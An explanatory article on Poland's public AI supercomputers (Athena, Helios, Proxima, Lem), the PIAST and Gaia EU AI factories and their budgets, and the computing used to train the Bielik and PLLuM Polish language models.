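# Poland's public AI computing: Cyfronet's supercomputers, the PIAST and Gaia AI factories, and the gigafactory bids

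## What public AI computers does Poland already run?

Poland has a small group of public supercomputers, funded by the Polish state and the European Union, on which researchers, companies and public bodies train and run AI models. Most belong to academic computing centres. The best documented, Athena and Helios, are at Cyfronet, the Academic Computer Centre of AGH University in Kraków, and centres in Poznań, Wrocław and Gdańsk have their own machines. The best-known models developed on these supercomputers are the PLLuM and Bielik families of Polish language models. Poland is also adding two EU-backed "AI factories", PIAST in Poznań and Gaia in Kraków, and several consortia want to build a much larger "AI gigafactory".

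The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the EU body that co-funds supercomputers and AI factories with member countries. Its machines include JUPITER in Germany, one of the ten most powerful in the world according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). PLGrid is the national network through which Polish academic centres give researchers computing time on the centres' own machines and on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland (Cyfronet, 2026).

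### GPUs, flops and precision

A GPU (graphics processing unit), also called an accelerator, is the processor that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits neural networks because training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers together. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has fewer, more flexible cores, and in an AI machine it mostly feeds data to the GPUs.

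The usual measure of speed is the flop, one arithmetic operation per second on numbers with a decimal point. A petaflop is a quadrillion of these per second, and an exaflop is a quintillion, or a thousand petaflops. Owners quote both peak speed, which is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the rate at which each can work, and measured speed, which is what the machine reached on a test. The TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses the Linpack test, in which the machine solves a large dense system of linear equations, as NHR@FAU's *ISC Top 500 2026* (2026) explains. Measured speed is always lower than peak speed, and Athena and Helios both reached a little under two thirds of their peak.

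Precision causes most of the confusion about AI computers. The TOP500 test requires 64-bit accuracy, meaning that each number takes up 64 binary digits and carries about 16 significant decimal digits. A simulation of air flowing over a wind turbine needs that accuracy because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers. They still train well when much of the arithmetic is done at 16 bits, which gives about three significant digits, or at 8 bits, which gives one or two. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so the same chip can process many more of them per second. The speedup varies by chip, so there is no fixed rate for converting 64-bit flops into lower-precision ones. Mixed-precision work has a separate ranking, HPL-MxP, and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise says the top three machines on it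 are its own (HPE, 2026).

HPE's *Academic Computer Centre Cyfronet AGH launches Poland's fastest supercomputer* (2024) lists Helios's performance at launch as 35 petaflops for scientific computing and 1.8 exaflops for AI. The AI figure is about fifty times the scientific one, although both describe the same hardware.

Cyfronet's AI performance figures for Athena and Helios are not directly comparable because they appear to use different number precisions. The figure for Athena, nearly 240 petaflops, matches Nvidia's 16-bit rating for its 384 A100 chips, at 624 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) each. The figure for Helios, 1.8 exaflops (1,800 petaflops), matches Nvidia's 8-bit rating for its newer chips, at just under 4 petaflops each. Both ratings also assume "sparsity", which doubles the nominal rate by letting the chip skip numbers that the programmer has set to zero in a regular pattern.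 As built, Helios was a little under four times as fast as Athena at 16 bits and about four and a half times as fast at 64 bits, rather than the 7.5 times that Cyfronet's figures suggest.

The same caution applies to the newest figure. BeBeez's *Gaia AI supercomputer launched in Kraków, Poland* (2026) attributes 10 exaflops and "more than a thousand" GPUs to the Gaia factory's computer. The 10 exaflops can only be a low-precision figure, because each GPU chip in Helios peaks at about 0.07 petaflops at 64 bits, and a thousand of those would reach only about 0.07 exaflops.

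### Athena

Athena is the older of the two Kraków machines. The Polish IT firm Format built it from 48 servers, each with two AMD processors and a terabyte of memory. It has 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or eight per server. HPCwire's *Poland Inaugurates Athena Supercomputer* (2022) reports that each GPU has 40 gigabytes of memory and that a 200-gigabit network links the servers. A large language model does not fit on one of these GPUs, so its developers have to spread it over many, which makes the network's speed almost as important as that of the GPUs.

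Cyfronet installed the machine in 2021 and officially launched it on 4 October 2022. According to Cyfronet, the Ministry of Education and Science gave almost PLN 12 million (about €2.5 million at the time) for the project. That is about PLN 31,000 per GPU, including the servers, which looks low for an A100 in 2021, so the grant may not have covered the full price.

Athena reached 5.05 petaflops on the Linpack test, out of a peak of 7.71, according to TOP500's *Athena* entry. That result placed it 105th when it joined the list in June 2022, and for a time it was the fastest computer in Poland. It also ranked ninth in the world that year for energy efficiency on the Green500, which orders the same machines by computing speed per watt. Athena achieved 29.93 gigaflops (millionths of a petaflop) per watt. Cyfronet points out that it did so with air cooling, while many efficient supercomputers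 use liquid.

Athena's TOP500 speed has not changed since, and its rank has fallen with every edition. Cyfronet's *Supercomputers on TOP500* records it at 154th in November 2023, 210th in November 2024 and 278th in November 2025. By June 2026 it ranked 306th on the TOP500 and 94th on the Green500.

On the latest list, the 68th, of 16 November 2026, Athena's 5.05 petaflops place it between two German machines, Levante (6.75 petaflops, 266th) and Otus (4.66 petaflops, 334th). The German machines' speeds come from TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), and their November ranks from Günsch's *Green500*, an article for the German technology site ComputerBase. Athena is unlikely to have moved far from 306th, because only 27 systems on the November list were new, the fewest ever according to TOP500 (2026).

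Athena's 384 GPUs do the same work as in 2022, so its fall of two hundred places in the rankings over four years is a poor measure of whether it is still useful. But research groups elsewhere can now get more computing power.

### Helios

Helios is a different class of machine. HPE built it to Cyfronet's design on its Cray EX4000 platform, the basis of several of the largest supercomputers in the United States. Installation finished in December 2023, and HPE announced the launch in April 2024. The machine has three parts, which the owners call partitions:

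- A CPU partition, at launch with 75,264 AMD cores, serves simulation: turbines and propellers, car crashes, the beams used in proton therapy for cancer.
- The GPU partition had 440 Nvidia GH200 "superchips" at launch. Each joins a 72-core CPU and one GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation in a single package, so that data moves between them faster than in a conventional server. Most AI work belongs here, including the training of Bielik models.
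- An interactive partition has 24 Nvidia H100 GPUs, by the count in Cyfronet's *Helios supercomputer*, for people who want to try something out and see the result at once.

The money came through EuroHPC PL (National Supercomputing Infrastructure for EuroHPC), a project that Cyfronet coordinates. Despite the project's name, Helios is a Polish national machine and is not part of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's own fleet. Its price is less clear than Athena's because neither Cyfronet's description of the machine nor HPE's launch announcement gives a figure.

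Helios's GPU partition originally measured 19.14 petaflops against a peak of 30.44, according to TOP500. The CPU and interactive partitions brought Helios's total peak to about 35 petaflops, and an extension of the CPU partition in 2025 raised it to 37. Cyfronet enters the CPU and GPU partitions in the ranking separately, so Helios appears on the list twice. The GPU partition entered at 55th in June 2024 and then fell much as Athena had, reaching 69th, 85th, 96th and, in June 2026, 116th.

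In November 2026 Helios's GPU partition rose to 53rd, two places above where it had started. Günsch attributes the rise to an upgrade that tripled the number of cores and raised the measured speed from about 19 petaflops to more than 53. That is well above the former peak speed of all of Helios, so the familiar figures of 440 superchips and 35 petaflops are out of date.

The machine's current GPU count has to be estimated, because Cyfronet has not published one and Günsch does not give one. The earlier TOP500 entry listed 89,760 cores, exactly 204 for each of the 440 superchips. The November entry lists the same type of processor and three times the cores, which would mean around 1,300 superchips, though the rise in measured speed suggests nearer 1,200. At the 8-bit precision used for the original machine's 1.8 exaflops, the enlarged one would have a peak of about 5 exaflops. Günsch also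 does not give the upgrade's price or source of funding.

Cyfronet reports that Helios's GPU partition placed third in June 2024 on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. The partition came eighth in both 2026 editions. Its November figure was 66.95 gigaflops per watt, more than twice Athena's, though that number needs a second look. Cyfronet also describes a system that recovers heat from Helios. The machine's Cray EX platform makes this easier because it is liquid-cooled, and heat is simpler to reuse from liquid than from warm air.

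The eighth place in November seems to rest on a measurement taken before the machine was enlarged. TOP500 lists two runs from before the upgrade. The full-speed run drew 317 kilowatts and achieved about 60 gigaflops per watt. The second, tuned for efficiency, reached 16.03 petaflops on 239 kilowatts. That is about 67 gigaflops per watt, consistent with the November figure of 66.95. TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems grow, and Cyfronet made a similar point in June, observing that most of its rivals in the top ten were much smaller than Helios. The enlarged partition is probably somewhat less efficient than the listed figure, but the difference should be modest because the chips are the same.

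### The other public machines

Outside Kraków, the largest public systems are in Poznań and Wrocław. The Poznań Supercomputing and Networking Center (PCSS) runs Proxima, which has a peak of 23.32 petaflops at 64 bits, and the smaller Altair, which has a peak of 5.88. The computing centre of Wrocław University of Science and Technology runs a GPU cluster called Lem, which has a peak of 20.37. Proxima's peak equals that of about 340 of the superchips in Helios, and Lem's equals that of about 290. In June 2024 Proxima ranked 76th among the world's supercomputers and Lem 80th. By June 2026 they had dropped to 147th and 162nd.

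Cyfronet's summary of the June 2026 list names eight Polish entries. One, The F.I.N, belongs to the private data-centre company Beyond.pl. The other seven, including Kraken-Fregata at Gdańsk University of Technology with 10.02 petaflops, have a combined peak of about 102 petaflops, and Cyfronet's three entries make up about 42 percent of that. Both figures predate the Helios upgrade, which must have raised them considerably. The total also combines GPU and CPU partitions, so it is only a rough guide to AI capacity.

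The ranking leaves out machines that their owners do not submit or that are too slow at 64-bit arithmetic to qualify, and some of these may matter for AI. NASK, a state research institute in Warsaw, has a cluster of 96 Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to a March 2026 report, but none of the eight Polish entries in June was a NASK machine. The B200 is one generation newer than the chips in Helios and two generations newer than those in Athena. Nvidia designed it mainly for low-precision arithmetic, so a 64-bit ranking would understate the cluster's capacity for training language models. The cluster has a quarter as many GPUs as Athena, but each is several times as fast at AI work.

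The table covers the main machines in service before the two AI factories. "Not stated" means that neither the rankings nor Cyfronet's summary of them gives a figure.

| Machine | Owner | GPUs | Year | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Cyfronet, Kraków | 384 Nvidia A100 | Installed 2021, started October 2022 | Ministry of Education and Science, almost PLN 12 million |
| Helios | Cyfronet, Kraków | 440 Nvidia GH200 and 24 H100 at first; perhaps 1,200 to 1,300 GH200 since the 2026 upgrade | Installed December 2023 | EuroHPC PL project; for the upgrade, not stated |
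| Proxima | PCSS, Poznań | Not stated | Ranked by June 2024 | Not stated |
| Lem | Wrocław University of Science and Technology | Not stated | Ranked by June 2024 | Not stated |
| NASK cluster | NASK, Warsaw | 96 Nvidia B200 | Reported March 2026 | Not stated |

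## What will the PIAST and Gaia AI factories add, and who pays for them?

By early December 2026, neither of Poland's two AI factories had its new supercomputer. PIAST, in Poznań, offers services on GPUs that its host already owned. The Gaia project, in Kraków, started in May 2026 and has not set a start date for its services. Their combined budget is about €170 million, which the EU and Poland appear to be splitting equally.

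### How the AI factory programme works

An AI factory combines an AI supercomputer with the help that people need to use it. EuroHPC wants each one to be a "one-stop shop" for its country, where start-ups, smaller companies and research groups can prepare their data, get computing time, take courses and consult specialists (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Start-ups and small and medium-sized firms get this support free. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 factories and 13 "antennas", national support centres that rely on a partner factory's computer. PIAST has one antenna, FAIMA in Moldova.

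To get a factory, a computing centre forms a consortium and applies to EuroHPC by one of several cut-off dates. EuroHPC's Governing Board approves the winners. It chose seven sites in December 2024, six in March 2025, including PIAST, and six more in October 2025, including Gaia. According to Radio Kraków, Poland, Germany and Spain are the only EU countries with two factories.

The computer and the services around it have separate budgets. According to *Gaia AI Factory*, a project page by OPI PIB, one of Gaia's partners, EuroHPC and the host country share the cost of buying and running the machine, and the EU's part comes from its Digital Europe programme. PIAST has a grant for services from Horizon, the EU's research programme. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, these services include consulting, training, ready-made datasets and places to test software.

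EuroHPC also buys the computers. The Austrian factory was selected in the same round as PIAST, and EuroHPC ran the tender for its computer. EuroHPC will own that machine, and an Austrian organisation will operate it. Gaia probably works the same way, since Cyfronet describes its job as installing, operating and maintaining the supercomputer and doesn't mention buying it. If so, Gaia's computer, unlike Helios, will belong to EuroHPC.

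Before it had an AI factory of its own, Poland joined the consortium behind the LUMI AI Factory in Finland, one of the first seven in the programme, together with Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia and Norway. On 31 August 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a contract with the manufacturer Bull for the factory's new computer, LUMI-AI, in Kajaani. Cyfronet expects LUMI-AI to start in 2027. Polish researchers already use the existing LUMI, and LUMI-AI may well be the first AI factory supercomputer they can use, since the two Polish machines are further behind.

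### PIAST

PCSS leads PIAST in partnership with Poznan University of Technology, Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań and Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. EuroHPC JU lists five target sectors: health and life sciences, IT and cybersecurity, space and robotics, sustainability, and the public sector. Planned uses include analysing medical images, monitoring production lines, forecasting harvests from satellite data and managing documents in public offices.

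PIAST held its opening ceremony in June 2025 without a new AI supercomputer. Poznan University of Technology's *Grand Opening of the AI Factory* still described PIAST as one of the centres "currently being established". PCSS's press release, *The Launch of the First Polish AI Factory*, listed five sectors and seven kinds of service, but no new machine.

PCSS inaugurated a different computer that day, the quantum computer PIAST-Q, which uses lasers to control electrically charged atoms held in place by electric fields. EuroHPC and the Ministry of Digital Affairs each paid half of its €12.28 million cost, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AQT to deliver rack-based PIAST-Q quantum computer to PSNC*. The operators plan to connect it first to Altair, one of PCSS's existing supercomputers, and later to the PIAST-AI machine, according to insideHPC's *Inauguration of PIAST-Q European Quantum Computing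 in Poland* (2025). PIAST-Q has 20 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and an ordinary laptop can simulate that many. It is useful for quantum computing research but does not noticeably increase Poland's capacity to train AI models.

The AI supercomputer is at least a year away. *PCSS Piast dynasty* (2026), from GÉANT, the organisation that links Europe's research networks, puts procurement in 2027 and full operation in 2028. So as of December 2026 nobody has ordered the machine. That is slow even by the programme's standards. The plan in March 2025 was for all six factories in PIAST's round to start in 2026, and bids for the Austrian computer closed in April 2026.

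PIAST's services can start before the new hardware arrives, and EuroHPC lists them as available from 2026. PCSS already has between 450 and 500 GPUs, since its annual report, *Raport 2025* (2025), gives both "more than 450" and 500. Most of them are probably in Proxima, whose peak speed corresponds to about 340 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. PCSS rents A100 and H100 GPUs to companies, and in November 2025 it held a "PIAST-AI Business Day" to show firms what they could do with its existing equipment.

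This split between services and hardware explains why Polish government slides from July 2026 on gov.pl list both factories under "existing EuroHPC investments" but also describe them as "powstające" (still taking shape). Both descriptions are fair for PIAST, because the organisation exists but its computer does not, whereas Gaia had barely begun by then.

How much computing PIAST will add is uncertain. PCSS writes that the factory will use "a further 450" GPUs, which would roughly double the number PCSS has now. Computing power should more than double, because GPUs bought in 2027 will be faster than A100s and H100s. But 450 looks low for the money. GÉANT puts the investment at €100 million, which is more than €220,000 per GPU, about three times as much as for Gaia. Running costs, storage and services will take some of the budget, but they would have to take most of it to explain the difference.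 The 450 figure may be an early estimate that will change when suppliers bid.

The funding figures for PIAST are also easy to misread. Research in Poland (2025) reported that the EU would give €50 million, about PLN 200 million, and that the Polish government would add PLN 340 million. Taken literally, this means the project would cost about €135 million, with Poland paying well over half. But the same article later attributes a different description to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, in which the PLN 340 million is money the government had "previously allocated" to AI factories, in the plural.

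The plural is probably right. If GÉANT's €100 million for PIAST is split equally, Poland and the EU each contribute €50 million. At the article's rate of four złoty to the euro, PLN 340 million is €85 million, which equals Poland's €50 million for PIAST plus its €35 million half of Gaia. This could be a coincidence, since Cyfronet had not yet applied for Gaia, but the ministry announced at the same time that Cyfronet was going to. PCSS says the Polish money comes from the Ministry of Digital Affairs and the Ministry of Science and Higher Education.

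### Gaia

EuroHPC selected Gaia on 10 October 2025. Gaia's consortium is much larger than PIAST's and covers most of the country. Cyfronet leads twelve members, including the academic computing centres in Wrocław, Gdańsk and Warsaw, the National Centre for Nuclear Research, and two state computing institutes, NASK and OPI.

The Gaia factory focuses on healthcare, space and large language models. Its partners include AGH's Faculty of Space Technologies for space, and the Institute of Mother and Child and Sano, a Kraków centre for computational medicine, for healthcare. Cyfronet says users could, for example, speed up diagnosis from scans, translate for public offices or track air quality from satellites.

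Gaia's launch in May 2026 caused the same kind of confusion as PIAST's opening. The w.media trade report *€70 Million Gaia AI Factory to be established in Poland* (2026) described the supercomputer as if it were already in Kraków. But according to Cyfronet's *Inauguracja Gaia AI Factory*, the event in the city's Cloth Hall was symbolic and marked the start of the project. Cyfronet describes the computer entirely in the future tense.

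Gaia's supercomputer is due to start in 2027, according to Do IT in Poland's *Kraków Launches Gaia AI Factory as Poland Accelerates European AI Ambitions* (2026). Evertiq's *AGH Kraków launches supercomputer in Gaia AI Factory* (2026) says it should be Poland's most powerful system by the end of 2027. Neither article names a supplier. EuroHPC JU lists the start of Gaia's services as "to be confirmed soon", and Cyfronet's *Gaia AI Factory* says access will be available through PLGrid once the computer is fully installed.

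EuroHPC does not appear to have opened a tender for Gaia's computer by early December 2026, although it published one in March for the Dutch factory, a winner in the same round. EuroHPC chose the first-round factories HammerHAI, in Stuttgart, and LUMI-AI in December 2024. It signed HammerHAI's contract about 15 months later and LUMI-AI's after about 20 months. If Gaia's contract takes as long, EuroHPC would sign it between January and June 2027. Gaia could still start by the end of 2027, but there is little room for delay.

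### What Gaia costs

Cyfronet puts Gaia's total budget at €70 million, which Poland and the EU share equally. Poland's half comes from the same two ministries that fund PIAST.

When EuroHPC announced the selection, deputy digital affairs minister Dariusz Standerski gave a slightly different EU share, about €38 million (PLN 150 million) out of a total of about PLN 300 million. The złoty amounts fit an equal split, so the discrepancy seems to come from the currency conversion. PLN 150 million was worth €35 million at the market rate of the time, about PLN 4.25 to the euro, but €37.5 million at the rounded rate of PLN 4 used in the PIAST announcement. The ministry's own statement that day gave the total as €70 million in two equal parts, so €35 million is the better figure for the EU's share.

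A third number, €12.5 million, is most likely the cost of the partners' work on training, user support, data preparation and help with applications. OPI lists it as the cost of a project that runs from 1 May 2026 to 30 April 2029, with €6.25 million of outside funding and €750,000 as OPI's own part of the budget. It cannot be the price of the supercomputer, because spread over a thousand GPUs it would be €12,500 each, and a current top-end AI GPU costs several times that even without the server around it. OPI also describes buying and running the machine as a cost that EuroHPC and Poland share under Digital Europe.

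Cyfronet calls the €70 million a total, so it probably includes the €12.5 million. That would leave €57.5 million for the computer and its running costs, or at most €57,500 for each of a thousand GPUs. The per-GPU figure also has to cover servers, networking and storage, so it is plausible but not generous.

### What 10 exaflops means

Trade reports give Gaia's speed as 10 exaflops. Spread over roughly 1,000 GPUs, that is about 10 petaflops each, which is possible only at low precision. Nvidia rates each GPU in its GB200 product at 10 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, the same generous basis that gives Helios its 1.8 exaflops. The GB200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper chips in Helios. HPE is using the GB200 for HammerHAI, and w.media's *HammerHAI Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) gives that machine's speed as over 15 exaflops, explicitly for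 inference, the running of finished models, which usually tolerates lower precision than training. For training at 16 bits without sparsity, 1,000 GB200 GPUs would peak at about 2.5 exaflops, a quarter of the speed reported for Gaia. Gaia's supplier may offer a different chip.

Cyfronet itself claims more modestly that Gaia will be "several times" as powerful as Helios. This comparison is fairer because a ratio doesn't depend on the choice of units, as long as both figures use the same precision. At 8-bit precision, 10 exaflops is about five and a half times Helios's performance at launch. But Cyfronet made the comparison before the upgrade that roughly tripled Helios's GPU partition.

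| Machine | GPUs | Peak per GPU, 8-bit with sparsity | Total peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios at launch | 440 | About 4 petaflops | About 1.8 exaflops |
| Helios since the 2026 upgrade | Perhaps 1,200 to 1,300 | About 4 petaflops | About 5 exaflops |
| Gaia as planned | More than 1,000 | About 10 petaflops | About 10 exaflops |

Gaia would be about twice as powerful as today's Helios. That is still a large addition, equal to around 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a common yardstick for AI computing. But users will not be able to use all of it for one training run because, according to EuroHPC's description, Gaia's GPUs are split into separate partitions for training and inference.

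Gaia could be Poland's most powerful computer for AI and still rank below Helios on the TOP500 list, which ranks computers by 64-bit performance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have less 64-bit performance than its Hopper chips, at about 0.04 petaflops per GPU in the GB200. A thousand of these GPUs would peak at around 40 petaflops, while Helios has already been measured at more than 53.

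## Who uses the computing time, and what did PLLuM and Bielik need?

Polish researchers get time on the country's public supercomputers through PLGrid grants, and companies and public bodies can use PLGrid too. The AI factory programme offers another route, aimed mainly at start-ups and small firms. Bielik and PLLuM both relied on Poland's academic computing centres, and neither needed a large share of their capacity. The main training run of Bielik 11B v3, described in January 2026, would have taken about five days on Helios as it was at launch. The run was short because the developers adapted an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

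### PLGrid grants

Cyfronet's *Rules for using computational resources* open PLGrid to anyone employed at a Polish scientific institution, to students and doctoral students, and to people who work with Polish scientists. Users register on the PLGrid portal and apply there for a grant, which is an agreement on how much computing they get and for how long. The usual unit for AI work is the GPU-hour, one GPU used for one hour, so a job that uses 100 GPUs for a day takes 2,400 GPU-hours.

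Each grant belongs to a workgroup of one or more people, who negotiate it, use it and later report their usage to PLGrid. Cyfronet's documentation from 2024 describes two sizes, pilot and "proper". A pilot grant gives 1,000 CPU-hours and 10 gigabytes of storage for a year, and the head of a research team can request one annually. Those hours would keep one 72-core processor in Helios busy for about 14 hours, which is only enough to try the system out. Anyone who needs more applies for a proper grant. Students writing theses can't apply for one themselves and use grants that their supervisors set up.

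Companies face an extra condition on Helios. Cyfronet divides the infrastructure that includes Helios into an "economic" and a "non-economic" part, in line with its funding agreement under Poland's Smart Growth programme. In EU subsidy law, economic use generally means selling goods or services on a market. Such a division is usually meant to stop research money from subsidising commercial computing.

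Polish scientists can also apply through the PLGrid portal for time on LUMI in Finland, and Cyfronet ran another call for applications in 2026. An earlier Cyfronet call, *Competition no. PLL/2024/06 for computational grants on the LUMI supercomputer*, set a standard limit of one million GPU-hours per request. Helios's original 440 superchips could supply at most 3.9 million GPU-hours in a year. LUMI's GPUs are slower than Helios's, but LUMI is still a serious option for a Polish team with a very large job.

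### Access through the AI factories

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three access routes for industry, and its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* gives the terms of the middle one.

| Route | Intended users | Computing time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Newcomers, start-ups and small firms | Small amounts for testing | Within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and small firms with some supercomputing experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most 3 months | Within 4 working days |
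| Large Scale | Developers of large AI models and applications | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over at most a year | After an evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month |

Start-ups and small firms can get free access, while other companies can pay for what they use, according to LUMI. Public authorities can apply through a separate EuroHPC JU call, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, which is also open to universities, research institutes and industry.

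Applicants can come from any EU country or from countries associated with the EU's research and digital programmes. A Polish start-up can therefore use an AI factory abroad now, before PIAST or Gaia gets a new computer. Firms from the rest of Europe will also be able to compete for time in Poznań and Kraków.

EuroHPC allocates its share of each machine through competitions like this one, and the host country allocates the rest. Industrial users can get up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share, according to adr-association.eu (2025).

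At Gaia, a thousand GPUs running all year would supply about 8.8 million GPU-hours. If the time is split evenly, as the costs are, 4.4 million of those hours would be European and at most 1.3 million would go to industry. 1.3 million hours would be enough for 26 Fast Lane projects of the maximum size, which would be useful for start-ups, but a few Large Scale projects could take most of that time.

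### Bielik

SpeakLeash, an open-science project that collects Polish text, developed Bielik with Cyfronet. The developers get their computing time through PLGrid. Their first paper and one from April 2026 acknowledge the same PLGrid grant.

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues built the first model from Mistral 7B v0.1, an open model from the French company Mistral AI (*Bielik 7B v0.1*, 2024). Mistral 7B has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They continued its training on 36 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Of these, 22 billion were Polish, and the rest were mostly English, to keep the model from losing abilities it already had. The training run used 256 GH200 superchips, more than half of those in Helios at the time.

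The developers said they adapted an existing model because they did not have enough good text to train one from scratch, and because doing so would have taken far more GPU time.

The first Bielik gained more in fluency than in general ability. On the team's own set of Polish tasks, the base model averaged 29.4 points, slightly below the 30.7 of the Mistral model it was built on. But it was much better at predicting Polish text and better at answering questions from a supplied passage.

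*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model made by enlarging the next version of Mistral's model and then training it further. The developers duplicated its 32 layers, joined the two copies and removed some layers at the join, which left 50 layers and about 11 billion parameters. A model of this size still runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The training data grew to 198 billion tokens, 90 billion of them Polish.

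The third generation kept the same design and used over five times as much data. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) report in *Bielik 11B v3* that they trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages, and that 54 percent of the documents were in Polish. Both 11-billion-parameter models were trained on Cyfronet's computers through PLGrid, presumably on Helios again.

Polish also takes more computing than English because Mistral's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, suits English better. It splits the preamble to the Polish constitution into 747 tokens in Polish but 408 in the official English translation. The computing needed to train and run a model rises with the number of tokens, so the Polish version takes about 80 percent more. A tokenizer designed for Polish splits the same Polish text into only 344 tokens.

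Ociepa and colleagues tried adding Polish tokens to Mistral's tokenizer for the first Bielik, but the model sometimes put Polish words together wrongly, so they went back to the original tokenizer. They also kept it for 11B v3, partly because that model has to handle more than 30 languages. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) returns to the problem for Bielik v3 models with 7 and 11 billion parameters.

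### PLLuM

The Ministry of Digital Affairs awarded funding for PLLuM in 2023, and a consortium of six institutions led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology released the first models in early 2025. The other members were NASK, OPI, two institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences and the University of Łódź.

Cyfronet was not a member of the PLLuM consortium, but it supplied part of the computing. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) names two machines, Cyfronet's Helios and Lem in Wrocław, which has 304 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The Wrocław computing centre and CLARIN-PL, a Polish consortium for language research, added Lem in 2023.

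The project released 18 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Like Bielik, the released base models were adapted from existing ones, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 and several Mistral models. The consortium trained some on all the text it had collected and others only on the openly licensed part, about 30 billion tokens. The models trained on the full collection have a non-commercial licence, so copyright limited PLLuM's commercial versions more than computing did.

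Kocoń and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, with its own Polish tokenizer, on about 180 billion tokens. It needed about 30 percent fewer tokens per Polish word than the original Mistral and wrote grammatical Polish. But it often made things up, and other models of similar size clearly beat it on the project's tests. The team blamed the shortage of text, since leading English-centred models train on trillions of tokens, and concentrated on adapting existing models from then on.

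The successor project, HIVE AI, continues PLLuM's development. The computing estimates below cover only the models in the 2025 paper.

### From tokens to days of Helios

By a standard rule, training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, the model makes its prediction using roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

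For Bielik 11B v3, the rule gives 6 × 11 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 7.3 × 10²² operations. The training time depends on how much of each GPU's peak speed the software can use.

The first Bielik paper gives enough data to estimate how efficiently the training run used its chips. Each superchip processed just over 9,200 tokens per second, which for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 0.39 petaflops. The chip's 16-bit peak without sparsity is just under 1 petaflop, so the efficiency was about 39 percent, which is good for a run on 256 GPUs.

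At the same efficiency, Bielik 11B v3 would have needed about 52,000 GPU-hours. That is just over the Fast Lane limit and would take a little under five days on all 440 of Helios's original superchips. The enlarged Helios could do it in under two days.

The true figure could be lower. The v3 report also gives a number of training steps and a batch size (the amount of text per step), and their product is only about half of 1.1 trillion tokens. The batch size is probably wrong, though, because the report says that the first stage alone used over a trillion tokens.

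The table applies the same method and efficiency to other models. Token counts include repeated passes over the data, and the last row is hypothetical.

| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Tokens processed | GPU-hours | Time on Helios at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7 billion | 72 billion | 2,200 | 5 hours |
| Bielik 11B v2 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 11 billion | 396 billion | 19,000 | 1.8 days |
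| Bielik 11B v3 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 11 billion | 1.1 trillion | 52,000 | 4.9 days |
| PLLuM 7B trial | None | 7 billion | 180 billion | 5,400 | 12 hours |
| PLLuM 70B on the full collection | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 180 billion | 54,000 | 5.1 days |
| Large model from scratch | None | 400 billion | 10 trillion (assumed) | 17 million | 4.5 years |

These are estimates for single successful training runs. The developers also used GPU time for failed attempts, small experiments and testing, which can add up to more than the final run. Teaching a model to follow instructions adds less. For the first Bielik, it involved 2.1 billion tokens, about 3 percent of the number in the main run. Of the three Bielik estimates, the one for Bielik 11B v2 is the least certain. The rule leaves out the work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, and that model trained on stretches of up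 to 32,768 tokens, so the true figure could be 50 percent higher.

The same method gives a total of roughly 100,000 GPU-hours for PLLuM's listed base models, or about two weeks on all of Lem, assuming one pass over the data for each model. The real total was probably higher, because the project repeated some data and its software may have been less efficient than Bielik's.

### Adapting a model or starting from nothing

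PLLuM's attempt to train from scratch would have taken Helios only about half a day, so a lack of GPUs does not explain why it failed. The project had enough computing time for many more passes over the same text, but repetition did not help much in its experiments. When the team trained another 7-billion-parameter model for four passes over the openly licensed text, the version from the first pass gave the best results. Bielik's developers used two passes for their first two models, so some repetition is workable, but it can't make up for having 180 billion tokens instead of several trillion.

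Adaptation avoids this because the original developer has already done the general training. A small amount of further training can then make a large difference. PLLuM's team finished training some of its models on about 500 million tokens of selected high-quality text, and those models scored much higher than the ones trained without this step. The step takes fewer than 20 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

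The drawback of adapting an existing model is dependence on the original. Bielik 11B v3 still uses Mistral's tokenizer, which fits Polish poorly, and some PLLuM models are subject to Meta's licence terms. Polish teams can also adapt only the models that foreign companies choose to release.

Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing. The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters (Petryszyn, 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*). A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the challenge in June 2026. Training such a model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 330 times as much computing as training Bielik 11B v3. Even the enlarged Helios would need more than a year and a half, with no time left for other users.

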